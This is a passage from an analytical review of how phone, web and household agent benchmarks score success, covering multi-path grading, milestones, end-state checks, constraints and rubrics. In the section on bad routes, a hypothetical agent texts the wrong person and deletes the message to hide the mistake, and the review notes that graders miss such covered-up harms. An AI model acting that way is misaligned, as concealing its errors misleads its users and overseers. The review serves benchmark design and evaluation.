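An average over many tasks can be somewhat higher, because short tasks produce large ratios, but not by enough. Simple tasks have between one and six steps. With the average fixed at 5.62, the mean ratio would be highest if 7.6% of tasks had one step and the rest had six. Even if the agent used all 20 steps every time, the mean would be

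$$0.076 \times \frac{20}{1} + 0.924 \times \frac{20}{6} \approx 4.6.$$

For simple tasks, 15 combinations of model and agent software have a reported value, and 13 of those values exceed this maximum. The same calculation for complex tasks gives a maximum of about 3.3, and 14 of the 15 reported values exceed it.

*MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the source of the efficiency measure, averages over successful attempts only. That rule does not explain the discrepancy, because one model, LLaVA-72B-NEXT, completed no tasks and still has an efficiency of 6.2. The step counts may include something besides actions on the screen, such as calls to the model. The preprint's text also gives one model's efficiency as 24.7, which is missing from its results table and looks more like a raw count of steps under the 25-step limit. Until somebody recalculates these figures, they are not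 good evidence of how many unnecessary steps agents take.

### What happens when more routes count

Xu and colleagues tested general models inside three frameworks, which are programs that turn a general model into a phone agent. AppAgent-v1 uses a single agent. MobileAgent-v2 divides the work among several agents and adds a reflection step, in which the system checks whether the last action had the expected effect. Mobile-Agent-E also plans ahead and draws on stored knowledge. The table shows the percentage success rates for some combinations of model and framework.

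| Framework and model | Simple, single-path | Simple, multi-path | Complex, single-path | Complex, multi-path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent-v1, InternVL2-40B | 1.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| AppAgent-v1, Qwen-VL-Max | 20.5 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| AppAgent-v1, GPT-4o | 18.5 | 19.8 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| MobileAgent-v2, Qwen-VL-Max | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| MobileAgent-v2, GPT-4o | 13.5 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 17.5 |
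| Mobile-Agent-E, Qwen-VL-Max | 32.5 | 29.5 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Mobile-Agent-E, GPT-4o | 27.5 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 26.5 |

On simple tasks, GPT-4o with MobileAgent-v2 rises from 13.5% to 25.5% when more routes count as correct, while Qwen-VL-Max with AppAgent falls from 20.5% to 12.6%. If the sample keeps the proportions of the full set, it contains about 600 simple tasks, so each difference has a standard error of around two points and both changes are too large to be due to chance.

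Multi-path mode raises scores by accepting routes that single-path mode rejects. The agent also has spare steps, so it can take a wrong turn, go back and still succeed.

In multi-path mode, the agent has to continue from wherever its own actions have taken it, because the grader no longer returns it to the reference path after each step. If it opens the wrong menu at the second step, it starts the third step in that menu and has to notice the mistake and find a way out.

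Some agents repeat themselves much more than others. Xu and colleagues counted repeated sequences of actions, such as going forward and back over and over. On simple multi-path tasks, GPT-4o averaged about 0.5 repeated sequences per attempt and Qwen2-72B about 2.4. On complex tasks, the averages were 0.1 and 3.4.

MobileAgent-v2's reflection step should help an agent notice when it is lost, and all five models tested with it did better on simple tasks in multi-path mode than in single-path mode. Mobile-Bench-v2 concludes that AppAgent is the better framework for single-path tests and MobileAgent-v2 for multi-path ones. The results only partly support this, because three of the five models still had higher multi-path success on simple tasks with AppAgent. Qwen-VL-Max, for example, reached 12.6% with AppAgent and 4.5% with MobileAgent-v2. Reflection seems to help agents handle the change to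 multi-path mode without making MobileAgent-v2 the stronger framework for every model.

Xu and colleagues also write that success is "generally higher" in multi-path mode and take this as a sign that the mode better reflects true ability. Success is higher for 12 of the 15 combinations on complex tasks, but for only nine on simple tasks. A higher score also isn't necessarily more accurate. On simple tasks, InternVL2-40B with AppAgent rises from 1.0% in single-path mode to 10.1% in multi-path mode. It may have found valid routes that the reference path excludes, but an agent allowed 20 steps for a task that needs five or six could also reach the final page by accident. The better argument for multi-path mode is that it tests whether an agent can recover from mistakes, which single-path mode cannot do.

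Partial credit and success rate can move in opposite directions. When Qwen-VL-Max with AppAgent switched to multi-path mode on simple tasks, it made more of the right choices at key nodes, which raised its step accuracy from 58.6% to 67.6%. But it reached the right final page less often, so its success rate fell. Reporting only one of these numbers would mislead readers about the effect of the switch.

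Specialised phone agents and reasoning models have only single-path results. Four of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-pro, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-32B, all scored 39.0% on simple tasks and between 38.0% and 39.0% on complex ones. A tie between such different models is unexpected. Many reference paths may include an action that a sensible agent would not choose, like the odd comment on the book review, so that no agent could score much higher. Running the four agents in multi-path mode would help test this.

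Some scores also changed between the preprint and the ICLR version of the paper. The multi-path success rate of GPT-4o with AppAgent on complex tasks rose from 6.5% to 16.5%, although its step accuracy is 61.7% in both versions. On the ambiguous split, Qwen-VL-Max with AppAgent went from 0% to 9%, with its step accuracy unchanged at 48.5%. Small differences between models in these tables are therefore weak evidence.

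### Who benefits from asking

Xu and colleagues tested whether questions help by giving agents the ambiguous tasks with either the full instruction or the shortened one with questions and answers available. Every model had higher type accuracy and step accuracy with the shortened version. The team suggests that a full instruction distracts the agent with details that don't matter on the current screen, whereas an answer arrives when it is needed.

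Mobile-Bench-v2 also claims that models of middling strength gain the most, because weak models cannot ask good questions and strong ones do not need to. Its examples are gains in type accuracy of 5.9 points for InternVL2-40B (weak), 17.5 for Llama3.2-VL-90B (middling) and 3.9 for GPT-4o (strong). The GPT-4o figure comes from the MobileAgent-v2 framework, while the other two come from AppAgent. The next table shows the gains, in percentage points, for every model in both frameworks.

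| Model | Type accuracy, AppAgent-v1 | Type accuracy, MobileAgent-v2 | Step accuracy, AppAgent-v1 | Step accuracy, MobileAgent-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-40B | 5.9 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama3.2-VL-90B | 17.5 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4v | 15.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The pattern does not hold within either framework. With AppAgent, GPT-4o gains 15.0 points in type accuracy, nearly as much as Llama. With MobileAgent-v2, the supposedly weak InternVL gains more than any other model. (The paper reports this gain as 15.5, but its scores of 61.5 and 76.0 differ by 14.5.) Llama got 7.6% of steps right with AppAgent and full instructions, the lowest of the six, so it is not a middling model on these tasks either.

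Type accuracy is also a lenient measure. GPT-4o's 15-point gain with AppAgent means that it more often chose the right kind of action, such as clicking or typing. Its step accuracy, which also requires the right button or text, rose by only 2.0 points. With 100 tasks of seven or eight steps each, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The only possible pattern in step accuracy is that the two models with the best full-instruction scores in MobileAgent-v2, Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o, gain little in either framework.

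The comparison has a more basic weakness, because the questions and answers do more than restore the deleted slots. As the movie task shows, they can reveal which section of an app to use and add wishes that the full instruction never mentioned, so an agent with the shortened instruction may end up with more information than an agent with the full one. The experiment also lacks a condition in which agents get the shortened instruction and no answers, so it can't measure how much the missing details lower performance or how much of that loss the questions recover. Giving the full instruction with the same answers available would separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of asking.

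The success rates on the ambiguous split are similarly hard to interpret. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OpenCUA-32B reach 43%, slightly more than they score on the common split. Yet Xu and colleagues write that end-to-end agents, which run as a single model without a framework, have trouble asking questions that fit the prepared ones. Some of these agents may have succeeded by guessing from the stored screens instead of asking. The benchmark doesn't measure how many questions an agent asked or how useful they were.

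### Newer models and later criticism

Most of the models in these results date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest is Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues could not test some phone agents, including AutoGLM and those deployed by phone makers, because of permission restrictions. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) evaluates somewhat newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but it uses different tasks and has each model plan the actions while a specialised model carries them out, so its scores cannot update those of Mobile-Bench-v2. The percentages above are more useful for showing how the scoring rules behave than for judging what phone agents can do now.

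Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), who built the competing benchmark *AmbiBench*, object that the prepared answers are rigid and tied to fixed points on a recorded path, so the test cannot respond to questions its annotators did not foresee. This seems right. For example, if the user cares only about colour and an agent sensibly asks about price on a screen with no prepared answer for it, the agent learns nothing. *AmbiBench* uses a simulated user instead of prepared answers.

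Sun and colleagues also list Mobile-Bench-v2 among the offline tests that suffer from "path rigidity". The criticism is fair for the ambiguous split and for every single-path score, but it overlooks the multi-path mode of the common split, where the rigidity comes from the stored graph and the query pool. They count 800 common tasks, not 12,854, because only 800 were used for testing.

Xiaomi's researchers have since built *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on live phones. They wrote 1,080 tasks for 80 Chinese apps by hand and had experts define the conditions for success. One task is to change a profile picture on the video app Bilibili to a random one. An agent passes if it clicks "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle", regardless of how it reached that page. The researchers collected at least five attempts at each task and revised the conditions when experts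 disagreed with the automatic verdict. Testing on live phones requires no stored graph or query pool, but it brings back the changing content that Mobile-Bench-v2 was designed to avoid. After each round of testing, an agent has to carry out 255 separate tasks to restore the apps, and it succeeds a little over 90% of the time.

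## Scoring several routes to the same result

A single-path test can fail an agent that makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent always chooses a valid action, and at each step it has a 90% chance of choosing the one that the benchmark recorded. On an eight-step task, it passes with probability

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

The other 57% of its attempts are false failures. The same agent would pass 59% of five-step tasks but only 28% of twelve-step ones, which makes long tasks look harder than they are. The calculation assumes that the choices are independent. If the agent's departures from the recording cluster in a few tasks, for example because it prefers menus to search boxes, it will fail fewer tasks overall.

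Designers can avoid marking valid solutions as failures by listing several valid actions for each step, by checking for milestones that every route must pass, or by checking only the end state.

### Several valid actions at each step

MobiBench, the offline phone benchmark by Im and colleagues, keeps one recorded trajectory per task and adds alternative actions to each step. It has 508 tasks in 66 apps and averages 2.95 valid actions per step. To book a flight, for example, the agent might start by tapping "Search Flights", typing the destination into the search bar or opening an "Explore Trips" shortcut.

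In pilot studies, annotators struggled to choose one default action among several good ones, and to list alternatives from nothing. They were good at removing wrong actions from a list. The team therefore built the dataset in four stages:

1. Take tasks from four existing benchmarks and keep their recorded trajectories as the defaults.
2. Have two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, propose every action on each screen that could reasonably advance the task.
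3. Have annotators remove wrong proposals and add missing actions. The project used 27 annotators, none of them experts.
4. Have three annotators check each step independently, and settle the final list by majority vote.

During a test, the agent sees a stored screen and predicts an action. If the action is on the list of valid actions, the grader marks the step correct and shows the next screen of the default trajectory, whichever valid action the agent chose. It also rewrites the agent's history to match. An agent that opens "Explore Trips" might next see the page that "Search Flights" opens, with a history in which it tapped "Search Flights". The agent fails the task if it predicts a single action that is not on the list.

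This reset keeps the dataset small. For the 105 tasks from *AndroidWorld*, annotators had to visit 991 pages, and Im and colleagues estimate that recording every valid trajectory would have required visiting about 6,533 pages. Mobile-Bench-v2's merged graph needs no reset but requires a stored map of the whole app.

The reset also means the agent never has to finish the route it chose. Scrolling down to look for more options may be a reasonable first move on many screens. An agent that scrolled on each of them would pass all those steps, but in a live app it would still be on the first page. The test also cannot show whether an agent recovers from a mistake, because the first mistake ends the attempt.

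### How often a recorded path penalises a valid action

Im and colleagues conclude from the average of 2.95 valid actions that single-path datasets have "up to a 66% chance" of penalising a valid action. The figure is $1 - 1/2.95$, which is right only if the agent chooses uniformly among the valid actions. Real agents tend to prefer some actions to others, and the person who made the recording may well have shared those preferences.

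Averaging also inflates the figure. If half the steps had one valid action and the other half had 4.9, the average would still be 2.95, but an agent choosing uniformly among the valid actions would differ from the recording at only 40% of steps.

The benchmark's own results suggest a much lower rate. The *AndroidWorld* tasks average 2.38 valid actions per step and 9.43 steps per task, so an agent choosing uniformly among valid actions would match a whole recording about three times in 10,000. Im and colleagues' agent passed 16.18% of these tasks under single-path rules and 33.97% with the alternatives allowed. The recorded action is always on the list of valid actions, so an attempt that passes under single-path rules should also pass with the alternatives allowed. About 48% of the attempts accepted under the longer lists therefore matched the whole recording, which over 9.43 steps means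 matching about 92% of the time at each step. The true per-step rate is probably somewhat lower, because shorter tasks are easier to pass, but it is far above the 42% that uniform choice implies.

Even a small chance of a mismatch at each step adds up. On all 508 tasks, GPT-4.1 in its best configuration scored 42.72% with the lists and 27.36% without them. This difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 32.68% with the lists.

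### What "94.72% agreement" means

To test whether the longer lists give the right score, Im and colleagues compared four ways of grading the *AndroidWorld* tasks. They ran the M3A agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each task. Three human judges examined the records of the live runs. The table shows success rates in percent, with tasks grouped by the average number of elements on their screens.

| Grading method | Up to 25 elements (43 tasks) | 26 to 40 elements (46 tasks) | Over 40 elements (16 tasks) | All tasks |
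|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-path, offline | 20.93 | 6.5 | 29.16 | 16.18 |
| Multi-branch, offline (MobiBench) | 41.86 | 21.73 | 47.91 | 33.97 |
| *AndroidWorld*'s own check, live | 44.57 | 23.18 | 14.58 | 30.63 |
| Human judges, live | 46.51 | 24.39 | 17.36 | 32.27 |

Overall, MobiBench comes much closer to the judges than the single-path test does. Im and colleagues describe this as "94.72% agreement with human evaluators", which sounds as if MobiBench and the judges reached the same verdict on about 95 tasks in 100. The figure instead matches the relative closeness of the two overall success rates:

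$$1 - \frac{|33.97 - 32.27|}{32.27} \approx 0.947.$$

The same formula reproduces the figures reported for the other two methods, to within rounding. A grader that passed 32.27% of attempts would score 100% on this measure even if every attempt it passed should have failed. The judges also rated the live runs, while MobiBench graded separate offline predictions, so they never graded the same attempt.

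MobiBench's overall result is close to the judges' partly because its errors cancel out. It is 4.7 points below the judges on the simplest screens, 2.7 points below on the middle group and 30.6 points above on the most crowded screens, which Im and colleagues call complex. On those screens, it passes the equivalent of 7.7 of the 16 tasks, while the judges pass the equivalent of 2.8.

Im and colleagues attribute this excess to the reset. Annotators tend to record the shortest route, so the reset puts an agent that picks a longer one back on the short one at the next step. That probably explains some of the excess, but it can't explain why the single-path test also gives higher scores than the judges on these tasks, because an agent that passes that test has taken every recorded action itself. With only 16 tasks, the smaller excess could be chance. The results support using MobiBench instead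 of a single-path test, but they don't show that it can replace a person in judging a particular attempt.

### Milestones in a partial order

Milestones, like the key nodes in Mobile-Bench-v2, spare the designer from listing every action. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, use them on a simulated phone with 34 tools and 1,032 test scenarios. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while mobile service is off. The grader looks for four milestones:

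1. The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts for the right person.
3. The agent has called the message tool with the right number and text, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The order is partial because the first two milestones can happen in either order. The agent may also try to send the message, get an error, and only then switch on the service, because extra steps don't matter.

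For each milestone and each turn of the conversation, the grader calculates a similarity between 0 and 1. It then matches milestones to turns in whatever permitted order gives the highest average:

$$\text{score} = \max_{f} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\left(v_i, s_{f(i)}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is one of the $m$ milestones and $s_{f(i)}$ is the recorded state at the turn matched to it. If the agent switches on the service and finds the contact but runs out of turns before sending anything, it meets two of the four milestones and scores 0.5. Within a milestone, the grader takes a geometric mean over the fields, so a wrong phone number gives zero however good the text is.

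Lu and colleagues also define forbidden events, which they call minefields, that reduce the whole score to zero. In one task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool for finding it. It should therefore never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times, because it would have to make one of them up. GPT-4 called that tool and scored zero.

Penalising only forbidden events can reward an agent for doing nothing. On the tasks that lacked a necessary tool, Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although their averages over all tasks were 29.8 and 73.0. Mistral often failed to recognise when to call a tool, so it rarely called a forbidden one, and Lu and colleagues regard its high score as a side effect of this. These tasks should also require an action, such as telling the user what is missing.

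Milestones take expert work, which Lu and colleagues say makes the benchmark hard to expand. One specialist wrote the scenarios, a second tried to carry them out in the agent's role, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with models. The team made the milestones easier to write by giving each domain (such as contacts or weather) one general search tool, which limited the possible routes. On a real phone, an agent could copy the number from an old conversation instead of searching the contacts. Milestone 2 would then be a hidden requirement, and an agent that missed it would lose a quarter of the score.

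*CRAB* (2024) reduces the work of writing checks by reusing them. Its tasks combine smaller sub-tasks. Each sub-task has a generator that produces part of the evaluation graph, and the designer joins these parts to grade the whole task. A check for one sub-task can be reused in many larger tasks, although any mistake in it will affect all of them.

### Milestones on real screens

*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies milestones to 496 tasks in 57 Android apps. The agent works on a live phone or emulator, and the grader searches the record of its run for "essential states" that annotators marked on a demonstration. When the task is to empty the Best Buy shopping cart, the final screen must contain the exact text "Your cart is empty" and another piece of text that identifies the cart page.

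Screens in live apps change, so LlamaTouch's grader first checks whether two screens are the same page, using Android's internal name for the page or the similarity of their contents. It then looks for the marked elements. For 441 of the 496 tasks, all the marked elements are on one screen, so in practice the grader mostly checks a single screen, usually the last.

People also judged the runs of four agents. The counts below follow from the published percentages for each agent.

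| | People accepted the attempt | People rejected the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaTouch passed it | 96 | 75 |
| LlamaTouch failed it | 25 | 1,778 |

LlamaTouch recognised 79% of the successful attempts, while exact matching against a recorded path recognised none. But 44% of the attempts LlamaTouch passed (75 of 171) had failed. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the reduction in false failures and an average accuracy of 94.9%. That accuracy is little evidence that LlamaTouch scores attempts well, because the agents failed so often that exact matching was 93.9% accurate without passing any attempt.

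These error rates affect weak and strong agents differently. LlamaTouch marked 4% of the failed attempts as successful and missed 21% of the successful ones. If those rates stayed the same, an agent that truly completed 6% of tasks would score about 9%, and one that completed 60% would score about 49%. A grader that overrated the agents of 2024 could therefore underrate much better ones.

Some false failures come from unnecessary milestones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting YouTube through the Play Store. An annotator who records the task on a phone with YouTube installed may mark the tap on "Uninstall" as essential. If the app is already absent, the agent has nothing to tap and is scored as failing even though the goal is met. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts review the milestones and annotating more than one route.

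### Milestones written by a model

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the milestones. The model receives the instruction, the available tools and information about the starting state, but no reference solution. It proposes several graphs of milestones, with a target of six. A program discards any graph that names a tool that doesn't exist, contains a circular order or relies on information that no earlier step produces. The method keeps each milestone that appears in a majority of the remaining graphs.

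The team compared the generated graphs with the expert graphs from *ToolSandbox*. The expert graphs contained 84.0% of the tool operations in the generated graphs. The generated graphs contained 81.9% of the experts' operations and 75.3% of their forbidden events. A harmful attempt can pass if the graph lacks a forbidden event. Valid attempts can also fail because of an unnecessary milestone. Majority voting removes odd proposals, but all the proposals come from the same model. If it usually proposes searching the contacts first, the vote will make that step compulsory.

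DynSTEER also grades the work between milestones on qualities such as efficiency, safety and recovery from errors. It can stop a run after a forbidden event, a low-scoring stage or a long period without progress. Shi and colleagues replayed recorded runs and found that early stopping would have saved 17.74% of the steps on ToolSandbox and 8.40% on 39 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

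They mainly claim that the method separates models better, citing an 85% gain on ToolSandbox in a measure of how far apart the models' average scores are. Wider gaps are useful only if they reflect real differences between the models. On SWE-bench Pro, the new scores reversed the order of two of the six pairs of models, and the comparison includes no human verdicts that could show which order was right.

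One of their examples shows how stopping early can go wrong. An agent asked to set a reminder made four failed tool calls, then found the right tool and met every milestone. ToolSandbox's own grader gave it 1.0. DynSTEER scored one stage of the run at 0.272, low enough to trigger its rule for stopping runs that seem beyond recovery. Shi and colleagues present this as a success for DynSTEER because the 1.0 didn't reflect the agent's inefficiency. But the agent recovered and set the reminder, so this is a false failure if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether users get what they asked for.

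### Only the end state

*AndroidWorld* grades most of its 116 tasks by inspecting the phone's files, settings and app databases. For a calendar task, it checks whether an event with the right date, title, description and duration exists. For a text message, it looks for the number and text in the message database. When it can't easily read the stored state, as with a timer that the agent must set but not start, it checks what the screen displays. Some tasks combine two goals, such as saving a note and sending its contents to someone, and award half the credit for each.

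These checks are only reliable if every attempt starts from a known state. *AndroidWorld* therefore fixes the versions of Android and the apps, and resets the phone's clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each task. Each task also has its own code for setting up the phone and cleaning up afterwards. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code for the 116 tasks, about 150 per task. They also found that live testing was about five times slower than offline testing.

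The method also restricts the choice of apps. *AndroidWorld* uses apps that need no login and can store their data on the phone, mostly open-source ones. Their screens have 22.7% fewer elements than screens from MobiBench's other sources. A designer who wants to test a commercial shopping app usually can't read its database and has to judge success from the screen.

The check works well for the apps it covers. In each of the three groups in the earlier table, its success rate is one to three points below the judges' rate for the same live runs. These are overall rates, so some errors could cancel out, but the rates show no gap like MobiBench's on crowded screens.

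With *WebArena*'s original graders, whether a solution passes depends heavily on what the program checks. For questions, the graders compare the agent's answer with a stored one by requiring an exact match, looking for required phrases, or using GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same. For tasks that change a website, a program finds the relevant content and checks it for keywords. For example, one task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The grader checks that the latest post's address contains "/f/nyc", the forum for New York, and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

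This check would pass a post saying "Nobody needs a car in NYC", which isn't a question, and fail one asking "Do I need a car in New York?" In another task, the agent must display the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, and the final web address must match a stored one exactly. An agent that reached the same list with an extra sorting option in the address would fail. The later WebArena Verified project revised checks of this kind.

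### The right result by a bad route

Suppose a user asks an agent to text Jane that the user will be there, and the phone's mobile service is off. The recorded path is to switch on the service, look up Jane in the contacts and send the message. The next table shows how four other attempts would score. The milestones are the four from *ToolSandbox*, and the end-state check tests only whether the right message went to the right number.

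| Attempt | Single path | Listed actions | Milestones | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up Jane first, then switches on the service and sends | Fail | Pass, if annotators listed the contact search as a first step | 1.0 | Pass |
| Copies Jane's number from an old conversation, switches on the service and sends | Fail | Pass, if annotators listed the old conversation | 0.75 | Pass |
| Repeats the same contact search 40 times, then switches on the service and sends | Fail | Fail | 1.0 | Pass |
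| Texts a different Jane, deletes that message, then texts the right one | Fail | Fail | 1.0 | Pass |

The first two attempts are fine, but only the end-state check is sure to give them both full marks. The third wastes time and money. The fourth does harm, because deleting the message from the user's phone does not remove it from the stranger's.

Comparing the whole message database with an expected version would catch an agent that left the wrong message in place, but not the fourth attempt, because the deletion restores what the mistake changed. To detect a harm the agent has covered up, the grader needs a record of what happened along the way. *ToolSandbox* saves the phone's state at every turn, so a designer could forbid messages to anyone but Jane and give the fourth attempt zero. Lu and colleagues also provide a check that a database has not changed between two milestones.

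Both methods require the designer to think of the harm in advance. A language model can check the trajectory for problems that nobody listed, though it makes mistakes. Reading a sample of the passed attempts would also reveal harms that the designer missed.

Waste is easier to handle, because the benchmark can count steps without deciding which ones were right. *AndroidWorld* usually stops an agent after twice the number of steps a person needed. That limit would end the 40 searches but would not catch smaller inefficiencies. Lu and colleagues report the number of turns separately from the score. In their tests, GPT-4o had the highest score, but Claude 3 Opus needed fewer turns on average.

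When a task fixes the result but leaves the route open, the end-state check should therefore decide success. The benchmark should also use forbidden events to rule out harmful attempts, and count steps separately. Milestones still show how far a failed attempt got, but they should be compulsory only when the requester would object if one were missing, as when a shop requires the customer's confirmation before the agent processes a return. In Jane's case, the source of her number should not be a compulsory milestone, because the user has no reason to care where the agent found it.

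## Grading tasks whose correct results differ

Two good plans for a long weekend in Chicago may have no hotel, restaurant or museum in common, so a grader cannot compare a plan with one stored end state. It needs a description of all the plans the traveller would accept. Designers can write that description as a set of constraints, a list of accepted answers or a rubric, or they can leave the decision to a language model.

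### Constraints on the result

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent searches a fixed database of about four million records, including flights, hotels and restaurants, and writes a day-by-day plan. A language model converts the plan into a structured form, and a program checks it against up to 13 constraints. Any plan that meets all the applicable constraints passes. Five "hard" constraints, such as the budget and the type of room, come from the request. The other eight are common-sense constraints that apply without the request mentioning them, such as including somewhere to sleep and not repeating a restaurant.

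Suppose a traveller wants three days in Chicago for at most $900, in a room that allows pets. The grader also applies the rule about restaurants.

| Plan | Cost | Room allows pets | No repeated restaurant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside hotel, mostly museums | $860 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Private room, mostly parks | $640 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Private room, same café every morning | $610 | Yes | No | Fail |

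The first two plans both pass, though they are very different. The three plans meet eight of nine constraints, so the "micro" pass rate is 89%. Two of the three plans meet every constraint, so the "macro" pass rate is 67%. The gap grows with the number of constraints. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed, it met 80.6% of the common-sense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all of them.

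The third plan may be a false failure, since many travellers would happily return to a café they liked. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that their rules rest on their own consensus. Some rules apply to everyone, because nobody can book one night in a flat with a two-night minimum. The restaurant rule is a matter of taste, which makes it a hidden requirement. It had little effect in practice, since about 10% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans broke it in the same test, while about two thirds broke the minimum-stay rule.

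Constraint checks can also pass bad plans. None of the 13 constraints covers opening hours, so a plan could pass even if it sends the traveller to a museum on a day it is closed.

Graduate students wrote one valid plan for every request, but the grader doesn't compare agents' plans with theirs. The written plan proves that the task has a solution. Xie and colleagues also used its cost to reset the budget, because with a generous budget an agent could pass without considering prices.

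In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo completed 0.6% of the test tasks when it had to find the information itself. *TREK* (2026) uses different tasks, and GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of its 533 solvable requests. The plans were physically possible 86.3% of the time but met all of the traveller's explicit and implicit needs only 50.7% of the time. Implicit needs are the hardest constraints to write fairly, because the designer has to decide what the traveller would want but hasn't said.

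### Household goals as logic

The same approach works for physical tasks. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines 100 household activities for simulated robots, each with a set of possible starting states and a set of acceptable final states. It states the goals in a logical language with terms such as "inside", "on top of" and "cooked". An object's exact position doesn't matter as long as the logical statement about it is true.

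An example in *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) pairs two apples with two jars. The goal is met if apple 1 is in jar 1 and apple 2 in jar 2, or the other way round. BEHAVIOR's score gives partial credit according to the acceptable option that the robot has come closest to completing:

$$Q = \max_i \frac{\text{number of true statements in option } i}{\text{number of statements in option } i}.$$

If the robot puts apple 1 in jar 2 and leaves apple 2 on the table, it has completed none of the first option and half of the second, so $Q = 0.5$. Putting both apples in jar 1 also gives 0.5, because it completes half of each option.

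A goal written this way doesn't cover the rest of the house, so a robot that filled the jars but knocked everything else to the floor would still get $Q = 1$. Srivastava and colleagues therefore measure separately how much the robot disturbed its surroundings. They also provide two definitions of each activity because people disagree about what a chore involves.

The learning algorithms tested in 2021 scored zero on the 12 simplest activities under realistic conditions. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reached an average $Q$ of 0.619 on 50 tasks of the current version and fully completed the task in 41.4% of attempts. Average $Q$ and completion rate can differ sharply. The system averaged 0.700 both for cooking a frozen pie and for tidying a bathroom, but it finished the pie in seven of ten attempts and the bathroom in only two. The failed pies earned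 nothing, while the unfinished bathrooms averaged 0.625. $Q$ is therefore more useful to a researcher tracking whether robots are getting closer to finishing a task, but the completion rate matters more to a user who wants a clean bathroom.

### Lists of accepted answers

Constraints are harder to write for a data analysis, because there may be no rule that separates a defensible choice from a poor one. For *BLADE*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) instead collected choices that experts would defend. One of the benchmark's 12 research questions is whether referees give more red cards to soccer players with dark skin than to those with light skin. An analyst might control for how physically imposing a player is, using body mass index calculated from height and weight.

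Eleven experts analysed the datasets independently, then judged one another's choices as well as alternatives that GPT-4 had proposed. They agreed on 75% to 80% of people's choices, but on only 13% to 27% of GPT-4's. After a discussion to settle disagreements, the reference contained 536 accepted choices.

The grader has to recognise an accepted choice even when it is worded or coded differently. It uses GPT-4o to judge whether two descriptions of a variable mean the same thing. For data processing, a program compares the resulting columns and the steps that produced them, so two scripts can match even if they run independent steps in a different order. Gu and colleagues checked 615 outputs from the parts of the grader that use a language model and found that 92% to 97% were correct, depending on the part.

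Precision is the share of an agent's choices that match the list of accepted choices, and coverage is the share of that list the agent reaches over ten runs. Coverage rewards variety, which a benchmark with one accepted answer cannot do. No language model covered as much as 13% of the accepted statistical models, mostly because the language models of 2024 kept producing similar, basic analyses.

A valid choice is missing from the reference list if no expert made it and GPT-4 did not propose it. If an agent makes five valid choices and one is not on the list, its precision is 80%, the same as if that choice had been wrong. The missing choice doesn't raise its coverage either. The list therefore favours agents that make similar choices to the 11 experts, and a stronger agent may lose more points because it comes up with more choices of its own. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that building a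 reference that includes every justifiable choice is difficult.

Such omissions may be common. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues tried to sort 1,120 items from AI-written analyses into a fixed set of categories, and about a third did not fit. At least one of the choices that did not fit changed an analysis's conclusion. Some of these choices may be invalid, although an independent AI reviewer had approved 86% of the analyses.

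The designer can reduce the problem by having an expert review the agents' choices that aren't on the list, adding the good ones and regrading every agent. Concentrating on the choices that most affect the results also helps. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, and a few choices of method accounted for most of the spread in their estimates. Even after the agents had read the five top-rated reports, several defensible choices remained, so consensus among agents would not have produced a single correct analysis.

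In BLADE's 188 multiple-choice questions, the agent picks the most or least justifiable of several given choices, so it cannot give an unlisted answer. The questions test whether an agent recognises a good choice, but not whether it would think of one.

### Rubrics

A research answer can contain facts that change daily, so it can't be graded against a stored list of correct answers. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 tasks that require searching the live web, such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has its own rubric, which divides the request into small yes-or-no questions, such as whether the wardrobe meets the stated requirements and whether the page the agent cites supports the price. A language model answers most of these questions, and a program combines the answers.

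The rubric is a tree, and its questions do not all count in the same way. Failing a "critical" question gives zero for the part of the tree it belongs to. Other questions earn partial credit. For a part $v$ with critical questions $K$ and non-critical questions $N$, the score is

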